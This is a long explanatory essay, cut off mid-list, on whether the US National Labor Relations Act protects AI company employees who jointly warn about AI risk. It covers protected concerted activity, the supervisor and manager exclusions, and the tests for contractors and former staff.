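# Does US labor law protect AI company staff who warn together about AI risk?

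## What the National Labor Relations Act protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the NLRA, or "the Act") is the main US statute on collective action by private-sector employees. Besides unions and strikes, its central guarantee covers employees with no union who act together over something at work. It might therefore cover staff of an AI company who jointly warn that the company's technology is dangerous.

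Most American jobs are "at will", which means the employer can end them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or law forbids that reason. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from firing someone for speaking out, because it restrains only the government. A researcher fired for signing an open letter therefore needs a specific law, or a contract, that forbids firing someone for that.

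Whistleblower laws fit AI risk badly. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for freedom to voice risk-related concerns. They objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. They consider California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for people at the leading AI companies, but it covers only disclosures about violations of law. An employee generally needs only to flag a possible violation in good faith, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. But there has to be some law that the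 company might have broken. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, and which releases it anyway behind safeguards that its own staff think outsiders could easily get around. They doubt that an employee who reported this in confidence to a government agency would have any recourse if the company then fired them. The gap has narrowed a little since they wrote. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025; Bullock and Arnold had described it, when it was still a bill, as prohibiting retaliation against people who disclose "critical risks" from the most advanced systems. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety even if no law has been broken. However, it protects only employees who report those dangers to the government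 or inside the company, so it would not cover a public open letter.

The NLRA protects employees who act as a group over their interests as employees. They don't have to show, or even suspect, that their employer broke a law by building its product. A company can comply with every safety rule in force and still violate the Act by firing people who protested together. This removes one obstacle for AI researchers but creates another, because a warning about human extinction is not obviously a complaint about anybody's job.

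### Sections 7 and 8(a)(1)

Section 7 of the *National Labor Relations Act* gives employees the right to form unions, join them and bargain through them. It also covers "other concerted activities", meaning other things that employees do together, if their aim is to bargain as a group or to give each other "other mutual aid or protection". Because both phrases include the word "other", concerted activity need not be union activity, and its aim need not be a bargain with the employer.

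Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to coerce or restrain employees who use their Section 7 rights, or to interfere with them in other ways. A violation is an "unfair labor practice" under the Act. Firing someone for exercising those rights is the clearest example, but threats and coercive questioning also count.

Lawyers call group action "protected concerted activity" if it falls within Section 7 and has not lost its protection. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which administers the Act, gives examples in *Concerted Activity*, a short guide for workers. They include circulating a petition for better hours, refusing together to work in unsafe conditions, and going with co-workers to a government agency or the media about problems in the workplace. The last example shows that a public statement can qualify.

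The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*, a collection of case summaries, includes some cases that are fairly close in form to an open letter. In July 2008 three construction laborers in Lakewood, Washington, posted a YouTube video in which, with their faces in shadow, they said they feared that the soil they were handling at a former toxic waste site contained arsenic. Within ten days the contractor had fired them and two colleagues close to them. The regional director considered the video protected because the men had accurately described their concerns about working conditions. The contractor settled during the hearing, with full back pay for all five. In another case the staff of an urgent care center sent the owner an anonymous letter opposing a 10% wage cut, and the owner fired the two who had written and edited it. The Board ordered back pay and offers of reinstatement.

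Workers' hiding their faces or names did not defeat either case, which is encouraging for a letter like Right to Warn, where six of the thirteen signers were anonymous. The subject matter is less encouraging, because arsenic in the soil workers are digging and cuts to their own pay are more directly tied to working conditions than AI risk is.

### The freezing machine shop

The classic judicial statement of the right for workers without a union is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). The company's machine shop in Baltimore had no insulation, and several of the eight day-shift machinists had individually complained to the foreman about the cold, without much result. On January 5, 1959, the low was 11°F (−12°C), and the main furnace had broken down the night before. The foreman saw the men huddling together and remarked that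 if they had any guts they would go home. One machinist, Caron, told the others this and said he was leaving. They talked it over, and all but one of the machinists walked out. One of them later testified that they had thought "maybe we could get some heat brought into the plant that way". At nine o'clock, the company's president ordered that the seven who had left be fired.

The Board ordered the company to rehire the men with back pay. The federal court of appeals refused to enforce that order because the men had left without first making a demand the company could have met. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Black wrote that Section 7 protects concerted activity whether it comes before, after or with a demand. He noted that these men had no union and no grievance procedure, so they "had to speak for themselves as best they could".

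The company also pointed out that it was already trying to repair the furnace that morning. Black answered that this might make the walkout unnecessary and unwise, but that the wisdom of a protest does not affect whether there is a "labor dispute", which the Act defines to include any controversy about the "terms, tenure or conditions of employment". This reasoning is useful to AI staff because a judge hearing their case would not have to decide whether advanced AI really threatens humanity, or whether the company's safety team already had the problem under control.

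The company also had a rule that forbade employees to leave work without the foreman's permission, and the Act bars the Board from reinstating anyone whose employer fired them "for cause". Black held that breaking the rule did not count as cause, because the rule would have prohibited even the most plainly protected walkout. If an AI company required employees to get approval before saying anything in public about working conditions, breaking that rule probably wouldn't count as cause either. The same reasoning does not extend to a rule that protects real trade secrets.

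But the Court said that Section 7 does not protect concerted action that is unlawful, violent or in breach of contract, nor the kind of disloyalty it had called "indefensible" in an earlier case. The machinists were protesting about the temperature of their own workroom, so Black had no reason to address the hard question for AI risk, which is how remote from working conditions a concern can be before it stops being about employment.

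The Supreme Court has never overruled the decision, but commentators disagree about how much it matters now. Strom, a union lawyer, argues in *Every Worker Should Know About Washington Aluminum* that it matters more than it did in 1962, when almost a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions. Unions now represent less than six percent. Strom concedes that an employer willing to break the law can fire people first and leave them waiting, probably for at least three years, for a reinstatement order. LeClercq (2025) argues in *Labor Strife and Peace* that protection for protest by non-union workers has gradually eroded, to the point where current doctrine gives employers various openings to fire agitators. The two views are compatible. Workers still have the right to act without a union, and individual cases are argued over the conditions that the Board and the courts have attached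 to that right.

### Who decides a case

An employee has to bring a Section 8(a)(1) claim through the NLRB and cannot take it to court on their own. The NLRB has a Board of up to five members, who act as judges, and a General Counsel, who acts as prosecutor and is independent of the Board. The President appoints all of them with the Senate's consent. Crystal Carey has been General Counsel since January 7, 2026, according to the NLRB's *General Counsel*.

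A case starts when somebody files a charge, which is an accusation. The NLRB receives 20,000 to 30,000 charges a year, according to its *Investigate Charges*. Agents in a regional office gather evidence and take sworn statements, and the regional director decides, typically within 7 to 14 weeks, whether the charge has merit. Lawyers at the Division of Advice in Washington review certain novel or significant cases, very likely including any charge over an AI-risk letter. Most charges are settled, withdrawn or dismissed during this period. If the director finds merit and nobody settles, the agency issues a complaint and its own lawyers prosecute the case.

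Under Section 3(d) of the Act, the General Counsel has final authority over whether to issue a complaint. The charging party can appeal a dismissal to an office in Washington that answers to the General Counsel, but no court can review the result. The General Counsel is therefore arguably the most important person in the process for an untested theory, because a General Counsel who thinks AI risk has nothing to do with working conditions can keep the question from reaching the Board.

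Two recent cases about technology workers ended with the NLRB's prosecutors, without a Board decision. Microsoft had fired two workers who organized a protest at its headquarters over the war in Gaza, and an NLRB attorney concluded in an advice memo that the protest wasn't clearly enough tied to their work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. Such a memo guides the prosecutors and is not a Board decision. At SpaceX, a regional director issued a complaint in January 2024 over the firing of eight employees after an open letter critical of Elon Musk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk's SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges* (2024). A complaint is closer to an indictment than to a ruling. The agency later dropped the case because it said it had no jurisdiction over the company, as the labor-law blog OnLabor reported.

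If a complaint goes forward, an administrative law judge hears it without a jury and issues a decision with a recommended order. The decision sets precedent only if the Board adopts it on review, according to the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions*. Either side can take the case to the Board, where a panel of three members often decides it, though the full Board usually takes cases that are novel or might change precedent. Board review can be slow. In a case about an Apple software developer, the judge ruled in January 2025 and the Board affirmed in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges* (2026). The developer had sent mass messages to co-workers about what the judge considered personal issues with management, and lost at both stages.

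The losing party can then ask a federal court of appeals to review the Board's order, and the Board can ask the court to enforce it. These courts have recently decided about 65 NLRB cases a year, nearly 80% of them in the Board's favor, according to the NLRB's *Enforce Orders*. The only further appeal is to the Supreme Court.

### The questions in a case about an AI warning

As of December 2026, neither the Board nor any court appears to have ruled on whether the Act protects a letter about AI risk. The law firm Constangy raised the Act in *What employers can learn from the OpenAI drama*, which is about the joint action of OpenAI employees during the company's 2023 leadership crisis. But that dispute was over who would run their employer, which is easier to connect to their jobs than a danger to the public.

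A Board agent with a charge over a warning letter would therefore have to reason from older cases about other subjects, and would meet these questions roughly in this order:

1. Is the signer an "employee" under the Act? Independent contractors and supervisors are not, and the courts have excluded managers as well.
2. Did the signer act with other employees, or on their behalf, and not just alone?
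3. Was the purpose "mutual aid or protection", meaning an improvement in the signers' situation as employees?
4. Did they do something that forfeits protection, such as telling a deliberate lie or attacking the company's products with no link to a labor controversy?
5. Did the employer punish them because of the letter, or for some other reason?
6. If the employer broke the law, what can the Board order? It can seek reinstatement and back pay, but it cannot impose penalties.

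The employee needs a good answer to every one of the first five. The employer needs to win only one.

A dispute in the fall of 2026 raises several of these questions at once. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who alleged that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information. Wang had also signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition in which AI company staff asked the US government to help slow AI development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. No NLRB charge over the firings appears to be public. If there were one, OpenAI's account would make the fourth and fifth questions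 central, but the researchers would also have to get past the second and third. Signing a petition with more than a thousand others looks like group action, but talking to an outside auditor or posting one's own fears on X may not be.

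## Which signers the Act covers: employees, supervisors and managers

The Act protects "employees", but its definition of the word excludes some of the people most likely to know about a danger inside an AI company. However, the definition in Section 2(3), in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, includes "any employee" and "shall not be limited to the employees of a particular employer". Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who sign one letter can therefore count as employees acting together, even though they work for competitors.

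Section 2(3) of the Act excludes farm workers, household servants, people who work for a parent or spouse, independent contractors and supervisors. It also excludes anyone whose employer is outside the Act, such as a federal or state agency, or a company under the Railway Labor Act (the separate statute for railroads and airlines, and the basis for SpaceX's exit from the Board's jurisdiction). A researcher who moves from a lab to a government AI institute or a state university therefore has no protection under the Act against the new employer, although the First Amendment offers some. At AI companies, the most important exclusions are those for contractors and supervisors, along with one for managers that the courts added.

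### Pay, expertise and job titles

Salary doesn't affect whether someone counts as an employee under the Act. An engineer with stock worth millions of dollars is an employee on the same terms as the person who cleans the office. Tech companies label most of their engineers "exempt", which can cause confusion, but the label refers to overtime pay under a different statute, the Fair Labor Standards Act.

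Expertise doesn't exclude anyone either. Section 2(12) defines a "professional employee" as someone whose work is mainly intellectual and varied, involves consistent discretion and judgment, can't be standardized by time, and requires advanced knowledge usually gained through long specialized study. Most AI researchers would fit this definition, and a self-taught engineer who didn't would still be covered as an ordinary employee. Congress needed the definition because it gave professionals a separate vote on whether to share a union with other staff, which it would have had no reason to do if the Act didn't cover them.

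Job titles don't determine whether the Act covers someone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act*. In its *Decision and Direction of Election* (2022) for technology staff at the New York Times, the NLRB approved a group for the union vote that included project managers and product managers alongside the engineers, and excluded only those who were supervisors under the Act's own definition. A Board agent can learn almost nothing about coverage from "member of technical staff", a title that some AI labs give to nearly everyone.

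Access to company secrets also doesn't affect whether the Act covers a signer. The Board excludes "confidential employees" from union bargaining units, but it uses that term for people who assist the executives in charge of labor relations. An employee isn't "confidential" in that sense just because they can download the company's unreleased models.

### The supervisor test

The 1935 Act did not mention supervisors. In 1947 the Supreme Court held that it covered them, and Congress amended it the same year to exclude them. Section 2(11) now defines a supervisor, and the U.S. Supreme Court broke the definition into three parts in *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001). A person is a supervisor if all three are true:

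1. They have authority to do at least one of twelve things: hire, transfer, suspend, lay off, recall, promote, discharge, assign, reward or discipline other employees, "responsibly" direct them, or adjust their grievances. Authority to recommend one of these "effectively" is enough.
2. Using that authority takes "independent judgment" and is not merely routine or clerical.
3. They hold the authority in the employer's interest.

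Any one of the twelve powers is enough, so a lead who can't hire, fire or discipline anyone may still be a supervisor because of how they assign work. But the power must be over other employees. A researcher who directs a large team of AI agents but no people is not a supervisor under the Act.

*Kentucky River* was about six registered nurses at a residential care facility in Kentucky. The employer refused to bargain with their union because it considered the nurses supervisors. All nine justices agreed that the employer had to prove this, since the Board consistently puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that someone is a supervisor. Employers also make this claim in firing cases. In a 2006 New Orleans case over five workers fired for acting together, the company claimed that one was a supervisor, but the NLRB judge disagreed and ruled for all five.

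The other holding in *Kentucky River* is worse for professionals. The Board had argued that a nurse does not use "independent judgment" when she relies on ordinary professional or technical judgment to direct less skilled staff. Five justices rejected this. Justice Scalia wrote for them that the Act's test is how much discretion a person has, and that the Board could not disregard discretion just because it was professional or technical. A senior engineer who directs junior colleagues therefore can't avoid the exclusion by arguing that they did so only because they knew more about distributed training.

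The NLRB therefore had to define the key terms again, and did so by three votes to two in *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc.* (2006). The case concerned "charge nurses" at a hospital in Taylor, Michigan, who oversaw a unit during a shift and decided which nurse would care for each patient. The definitions apply to every industry, and most disputes about AI staff would probably depend on three of them.

To "assign" an employee means to designate their place of work (such as a department), their time of work (such as a shift) or their significant overall duties. It doesn't include giving one-off instructions. In the majority's example, putting a shop employee in charge of restocking shelves is an assignment, but telling them to restock the toasters before the coffeemakers isn't. At an AI lab, deciding that an engineer will spend the next quarter on safety evaluations looks like an assignment, while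 asking them to rerun a failed experiment does not.

To direct somebody "responsibly" means to answer for their work. The employer must have given the lead authority to direct and correct the work, and the lead must face possible bad consequences for failing to do so. The hospital failed to prove this. Its best evidence was that it had once disciplined a charge nurse for making unfair assignments, but the Board said this showed only that she was accountable for her own performance.

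"Independent judgment" means forming an opinion by comparing information, free of other people's control, and with more discretion than a routine decision takes. A decision doesn't qualify if a rule determines the answer or the answer is obvious. Assigning nurses by weighing each one's skills against each patient's needs takes independent judgment. Assigning the only available nurse who knows sign language to the one patient who needs it does not, and neither does dividing work purely to even out the load.

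The Board found that twelve of the hospital's permanent charge nurses were supervisors, because they matched staff to patients on every shift they worked. Charge nurses in the emergency room remained employees, because they only rotated people through areas, which took no independent judgment. Nurses who took occasional turns as charge nurse also remained employees, because the hospital hadn't shown that they spent a "regular and substantial" part of their time on it. Regular means on a pattern or schedule, and the Board has found as little as 10 to 15 percent of working time substantial. Four hours a week is 10 percent of a forty-hour job, so a researcher who mostly does research but allocates the team's work every Monday morning is close to that threshold. Standing in for a manager who is on vacation probably wouldn't count.

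The dissenters thought that the majority's reading could strip most professionals of the Act's protection. The majority denied this, and *Croft Metals*, decided the same day, gave it some support. In that case, the Board considered "lead persons" in a window factory who managed their teams, corrected poor work and could move people around. It found that they weren't supervisors because existing guidelines limited their judgment, according to Fisher Phillips' *NLRB Rulings Regarding Supervisors Provide Clarity But May Spark Controversy*. But research labs have few such guidelines, and deciding who should work on which problem usually takes real judgment about people's abilities. The dissenters' worry therefore seems more apt for an AI lab than for the factory.

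*Oakwood* is still the governing decision. A Senate bill described by the Congressional Research Service would have narrowed the definition of a supervisor, but it did not become law. The present General Counsel does not appear to want a change, since *Oakwood* is not on her list of precedents for the Board to reconsider (Carey, 2026, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*).

### When a supervisor joins the protest

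The Act generally doesn't protect a supervisor who signs a warning letter. The leading case began at a car dealership in April 1980. Two crew chiefs, each in charge of a set of salesmen, went to a union meeting and learned that they couldn't be part of the group the union hoped to represent. One of them, Terry Doss, declined to sign a union card. When the dealership began firing salesmen who supported the union, Doss asked a manager why it was getting rid of one of its best men. He then asked a second manager, and kept pressing until that manager told him he was fired too.

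In *Parker-Robb Chevrolet, Inc.* (1982), the NLRB ruled that the dealership had broken the law by firing six salesmen but not by firing Doss, a supervisor. An administrative law judge had sided with Doss, relying on older cases that protected supervisors fired as part of a wider campaign against employees. The Board overruled those cases. It accepted that employees nearly always feel some effect when a supervisor is fired for protesting, but considered that effect too indirect to override Congress's exclusion of supervisors from the Act. Such a firing does not violate the Act even if the employer hopes it will frighten employees into giving up.

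The exceptions are narrow. An employer may not fire a supervisor for testifying against it at a Board hearing or in a union grievance procedure, for refusing to commit an unfair labor practice, or for failing to stop employees from unionizing. These rules exist to protect employees' rights, and supervisors benefit only indirectly.

The exception for refusing to commit an unfair labor practice is the one most likely to matter after an AI letter. Suppose an executive tells the head of an evaluations team to fire two researchers because they signed, she refuses, and the company fires her as well. She has a claim if firing the researchers would have been illegal, which depends on whether the Act protects the letter. If she signed the letter herself and the company fired her for that, she has no claim. It is less clear whether she would have a claim if she had only objected to how the company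 treated the researchers. The Board did not decide that question because nobody in the case had argued that the dealership fired Doss for protesting its unfair labor practices.

Within months of the decision, Bethel (1982) called it a questionable reform in *The NLRB and the Discharge of Supervisors*. But a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1983, and it remains the rule.

### The managers the courts excluded

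The exclusion of managers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), since no provision of the Act excludes managers as such. The case concerned buyers at an aerospace company who wanted a union. The Board had said that even if the buyers were "managerial employees", the Act covered them unless a union would create a conflict of interest in their work. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, concluding that Congress had meant to exclude everyone who is truly managerial, including those with nothing to do with labor relations. It used a definition from the Board's earlier decisions, under which managerial employees are those who formulate and carry out management's policies by expressing the employer's decisions and putting them into effect. The Court sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the buyers were managers.

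Read broadly, that definition could cover many AI researchers, because their findings affect what their company builds and when it releases it. A company could also point to *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), in which the Court held, again by five to four, that the full-time professors of a private university in New York were managers. Together, the professors decided which courses the university offered, how it graded and whom it admitted. Researchers at some labs choose their own problems and have a say in the company's plans, which seems a little like the professors' role.

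But the Court limited its reasoning in a way that helps them. A professional is managerial only if they represent management's interests by taking or recommending discretionary actions that effectively control or implement the employer's policy. Somebody who uses professional judgment in the ordinary course of a project remains an employee. For example, the Court noted that the Board treats architects and engineers who captain project teams as employees, even if they have substantial planning responsibility and authority to direct and evaluate the team.

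One decision the Court cited for this, the NLRB's *General Dynamics Corp* (1974), is probably the closest precedent for a research lab. A union wanted to represent professional staff at the company's aerospace division in San Diego. The company replied that about 1,064 senior engineers and scientists were managers, supervisors, confidential employees or some combination. On the managerial question, the Board reasoned that professional work always takes discretion and judgment, and that work can influence a company's direction without making the person who does it a manager. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose test results persuade executives to delay a model has influenced policy but isn't a manager.

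*General Dynamics* and *Yeshiva* still give a project lead good protection against being classed as a manager, but weaker protection against being classed as a supervisor. Both came before *Kentucky River*, in which the Court stopped the Board from discounting technical judgment when deciding who is a supervisor. Either classification is enough to exclude the lead from the Act.

### Four jobs at an AI lab

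No published Board decision appears to classify the staff of a frontier AI lab, so these examples apply the general tests to typical jobs.

An individual researcher, who trains models or runs evaluations and has nobody reporting to them, is an employee. That remains true if the researcher interviews job candidates as one of six people on a panel, with a hiring committee above it. Power to recommend hiring can make somebody a supervisor, and *Oakwood* has an example of a nurse whose hiring recommendations would involve independent judgment. But the Board normally treats a recommendation as "effective" only if managers act on it without looking into the matter themselves. Peer feedback matters only if it directly affects somebody's pay or job, because evaluating colleagues is not one of the twelve powers.

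A technical lead without personnel powers is much harder to classify. The lead sets the technical direction for perhaps five people and reviews their code, while a separate manager deals with pay and promotion. The lead's status depends mostly on who decides which person does what. If team members pick tasks from a shared list, or if the research director fixes each person's project, the lead is an employee. If the lead assigns one engineer to three months of interpretability work because she is good at it, and another to maintain the data pipeline because he isn't, the lead may be a supervisor, like the permanent charge nurses at the Michigan hospital.

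The company could also try to show that the lead "responsibly directs" the team. It would need to prove that the lead has authority to correct other people's work and faces consequences when they do it badly. A poor performance review after a late project might not prove the second point, because the lead could have been marked down for their own planning. A poor review because of a colleague's careless experiments would be better evidence. Planning documents, chat messages and old performance reviews would probably matter more than the official job description, since the Board looks at the authority a person actually has.

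Because the company bears the burden of proof, unclear evidence favors the lead. The NLRB also observed in *Parker-Robb* that an employer that acts on a sincere but mistaken belief that somebody isn't an employee does so at its own risk. So a lab breaks the law if it fires a lead for signing a protected letter after being wrongly advised that leads are supervisors.

A team head who rates and hires is almost certainly a supervisor. Choosing whom to hire is on the Act's list of supervisory powers, it takes independent judgment, and one power is enough. This holds even if the person spends four days out of five on research, because the fifth day is 20 percent of their working time. The answer could change if the authority isn't real. If a central committee makes the hiring decisions after its own interviews, and another committee regularly rewrites the ratings before they affect anyone's bonus,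 the team head may only be giving advice, though that argument would be risky to rely on after being fired.

A different test applies to the policy author, who writes the company's safety framework, the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A policy author who supervises no one falls outside the supervisor exclusion, but writing company policy sounds like a manager's job. The answer depends on who makes the choices and how often executives adopt the author's proposals. If executives set the thresholds and the author turns them into clear text, or if the author's drafts are one input among several and executives often change them, the author is a professional, not a manager. But if executives nearly always adopt what the author proposes, or if the author personally decides whether a model has met the company's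 conditions for release, the author is probably a manager. In a 2014 case about Pacific Lutheran University, the Board said that professors' recommendations count as control over policy only if the administration almost always follows them. That standard is for universities, but a policy author would want the Board to apply something like it.

As a result, the more weight a company gives to someone's judgment about safety, the less likely the Act is to protect them if they warn the public.

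### Former staff

Many signers of the Right to Warn letter had already left their companies. Section 2(3) expressly includes former workers whose work stopped because of a current labor dispute or an unfair labor practice, and who haven't found a regular and substantially equivalent job. This includes a researcher whom the company illegally fired for signing, until they find such a job.

The clause does not cover a researcher who resigned a year before signing, but it adds people to the definition of "employee" and does not exclude other former staff. The Board has long read "employee" to mean working people generally, including former employees of the company involved in the case, as it held in *Little Rock Crate & Basket* (1977). However, the Supreme Court decided in 1971 that retirees are not "employees" on whose behalf a union can insist on bargaining. Someone in mid-career who has moved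 from one lab to another seems to fit the Board's reading better than a retiree does.

A company can't fire someone who has left, so a former employee's status under the Act would matter mainly if the company threatened their stock or sued them over an exit agreement. The new employer may be the bigger worry. Suppose a former OpenAI researcher now works at Anthropic and signs a letter that embarrasses both companies. The researcher is a current employee of Anthropic, even though some of the other signers work for a different company.

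### Contractors

AI companies use many outside workers, from data labelers to security experts who test a model for weaknesses before release. These workers can be employees under the Act even if their agreements label them independent contractors.

The current test for whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor comes from *Atlanta Opera*, a June 2023 decision about makeup artists, wig artists and hairstylists who wanted a union. The Board found that they were employees, restored a test from 2014 and overruled its 2019 *SuperShuttle* decision, according to the NLRB's *Board Modifies Independent Contractor Standard under National Labor Relations Act*. The Board now weighs factors such as how closely the company controls the work, who provides the tools and how long the job lasts. A worker's opportunity to run their own business is also a factor, but it counts for much less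 than it did under *SuperShuttle*. Some factors in the opera case pointed toward contractor status, since the stylists had a distinct occupation and specialized skills and could work for other employers, according to Fisher Phillips' *Labor Board Returns Stricter Independent Contractor Standard*. The Board decided that the other factors outweighed these.

Specialized skill therefore does not by itself rule out employee status for a technical contractor. A contractor who has worked for a year in the lab's office, on its computers and under a lab manager's daily direction has a good argument for being an employee, while a consultant who spends two weeks testing models for each of four companies probably doesn't.

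It is uncertain how long this test will last. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has rejected it twice, so it is doubtful that a court would enforce an order that depends on it, as Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to Pre-2019 Independent Contractor Standard* (2023) noted. Any employer that loses before the Board can appeal to that court. The Board may also change the test. Republicans have had a 3–1 majority since August 2026, and by custom the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent. National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery* names employee classification among the areas they could revisit. They overturned their first precedent in September 2026, on how far the Act protects workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *Atlanta Opera* is not on Carey's list of targets, although she wrote that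 the list was incomplete. As of December 2026, there were no reports that the Board had overruled it. A precedent stays binding until the Board replaces it, as Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) points out.

Workers who come through a staffing agency are usually employees, but of the agency. Under a rule that the Board reinstated in February 2026, the lab is also their employer only if it has and uses "substantial direct and immediate control" over an essential condition of their work, such as pay, hours, discipline or supervision (National Law Review, *Top Five Labor Law Developments for February 2026*, 2026). A lab whose manager directs an agency worker's tasks every day may well meet that standard, but occasional instructions would not be enough.

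### Staff outside the United States

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some potential signers work under British law. Courts presume that an American statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provided otherwise, and nothing in Section 2 clearly does so. The Act's definition of commerce mentions trade with foreign countries, but courts have not treated such standard wording as enough.

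The Act's protection depends on where a person works, and even a short trip abroad can matter. The Board once applied the Act to American tree trimmers whom their company, Asplundh, had sent from Ohio to Canada for a temporary job, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2004 because the events had taken place in Canada. A DeepMind researcher who lives and works in London therefore almost certainly has to rely on British employment law, while a colleague in California can use the Act even though the company's headquarters is abroad. The Act has no citizenship requirement, so being on a work visa doesn't affect whether a researcher in San Francisco counts as an employee.

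### Signing beside executives

Staff of different ranks often sign the same open letter about AI, and executives were among the signers of Pacing the Frontier. An ordinary employee doesn't lose protection because a supervisor or an executive signed too. In *Parker-Robb*, all six salesmen won even though two crew chiefs had attended the union meeting. The exclusion applies to each person separately, so signing the same letter can be protected for a junior engineer and unprotected for a vice president.

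The mix of signers matters if too few of them are employees under the Act. A researcher who signs with four vice presidents and nobody else would struggle to show that they acted with other employees. A letter that executives wrote as a statement of company policy and then asked staff to sign would also look less like a protest by workers.

The company might also fire only the executives who signed. Under *Parker-Robb*, that would be legal in most cases, even if it alarmed everyone else who signed. But the NLRB warned that an employer breaks the law if it later uses such a firing to threaten its employees. For example, a chief executive could probably fire a vice president over the letter without violating the Act, but if the Act protects the letter, then telling the researchers that they could be next would probably be a violation.

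## Whether a warning counts as group action

Section 7 protects only "concerted" activities, a term the Act doesn't define, so a signer who is an employee must also have acted as part of a group in some sense. A letter that several employees sign together is concerted on any reading. But some people warn about AI alone, in a memo or a post on X, and the Act protects a lone employee only if what they did has some link to group action. The main cases are about what kind of link is enough.

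### The truck driver with bad brakes

Kenneth Prill hauled boats for a company in Tecumseh, Michigan, with a truck and trailer whose brakes kept failing. He complained to the company, and on one trip he stopped voluntarily at an Ohio inspection station, where officials cited the trailer for several defects. In July 1979 the brakes caused an accident in Tennessee. The company's president told him to get the equipment home as best he could. Prill instead called state inspectors, who ordered it off the road. When he got back, a vice president fired him, saying "we can't have you calling the cops like this all the time".

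A judge ruled for Prill under *Alleluia Cushion*, a 1975 decision in which the NLRB presumed that an employee who invokes a safety law has their colleagues' support unless the colleagues disavow it. In *Meyers Industries, Inc. and Kenneth P. Prill* (1984), the Board overruled *Alleluia* and upheld the firing. It now required that an employee act "with or on the authority of other employees", which ruled out anyone acting purely for themselves. The Board objected that the old presumption had let it decide what workers ought to care about as a group without checking whether they had taken the matter up.

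The Board said it was outraged at an employer that had endangered its own driver and other people on the highway, but added that it was "neither God nor the Department of Transportation". The ruling is bad for an AI researcher who acts alone, because one person's warning doesn't become concerted just because the danger threatens many people.

Another driver, Ben Gove, had complained about the same truck while Prill was in the room. The Board treated these as two individual complaints because nothing showed that the men had acted together or relied on each other. By the same logic, ten researchers who each post their fears about a new model in the same week, without having talked about it, have acted individually.

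The D.C. Circuit, in *Kenneth P. Prill v. National Labor Relations Board* (1985), sent the case back because the Board had wrongly assumed that the Act left it no choice in how to define "concerted" activity. By then the Supreme Court had held in *City Disposal* (1984) that another driver's refusal to drive an unsafe truck was concerted even though he acted alone. His union's contract gave him the right to refuse, and enforcing the contract continued the group effort that had produced it. An AI researcher without a union contract can't use that argument. Prill couldn't either, and he lost again when the Board reconsidered *Meyers Industries, Inc. and Kenneth P. Prill* (1986) and kept its definition. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 1987.

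### Talk that looks toward group action

In its 1986 decision, the Board also said that one person's act can be concerted if the employee is trying "to initiate or to induce or to prepare for group action" or is bringing a "truly group" complaint to management.

The idea of preparing for group action comes from *Mushroom Transportation Company v. NLRB* (1964), a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Charles Keeler, a part-time driver, often told other drivers about their rights to holiday pay and vacations, and that the company was giving trips to outside drivers. The company's president heard that he was a troublemaker and stopped giving him work. The court accepted that a conversation between only a speaker and a listener can be concerted, but the speaker must at least be aiming at group action, or the talk must have some relation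 to group action in the employees' interest. It found no evidence of either in Keeler's conversations, so he lost. Still, the court thought that preliminary talk should not lose protection just because it comes to nothing, since any group action has to start with one person talking to another.

An employee who raises a group complaint needs no formal authority from the group. The NLRB gave the example of *Walter Brucker* (1984), in which two employees had discussed a wage problem they shared. One held back his own complaint because he was relying on the other to resolve the problem, and that was enough to make the other's complaint concerted.

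A 1965 case, *Continental Mfg.*, had the opposite outcome, on facts that resemble a safety memo. An employee named Ramirez handed the owner a letter saying that most of the staff were disgusted with their treatment. "We all want to continue working here with you," she wrote. Despite the word "we," the Board decided that the letter was not concerted, because she had consulted nobody about it, nothing showed that colleagues shared her criticisms, and she hadn't meant it to enlist their support. The Board relied on this case when it ruled against Prill.

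### One employee speaking in front of others

The Board has more recently changed its position on whether an employee who speaks up in front of colleagues, without having planned it with them, is taking group action. This could easily happen at an AI company, for example if a researcher objects to a release date at an all-hands meeting.

In *WorldMark by Wyndham* (2011), an employee questioned a supervisor, with colleagues present, about a new rule that they must tuck in their shirts. He spoke of "we" and "us", and a colleague joined in. The Board found this concerted. It overruled that decision in *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), which concerned a worker who had complained to a manager, in front of colleagues, that an arriving customer tipped badly. The 2019 Board thought that *WorldMark* had made any protest in a group setting automatically concerted. It listed five facts that would support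 an inference that a speaker was trying to start group action:

1. The employer had called the meeting to announce a decision about working conditions.
2. The decision affected several of the employees there.
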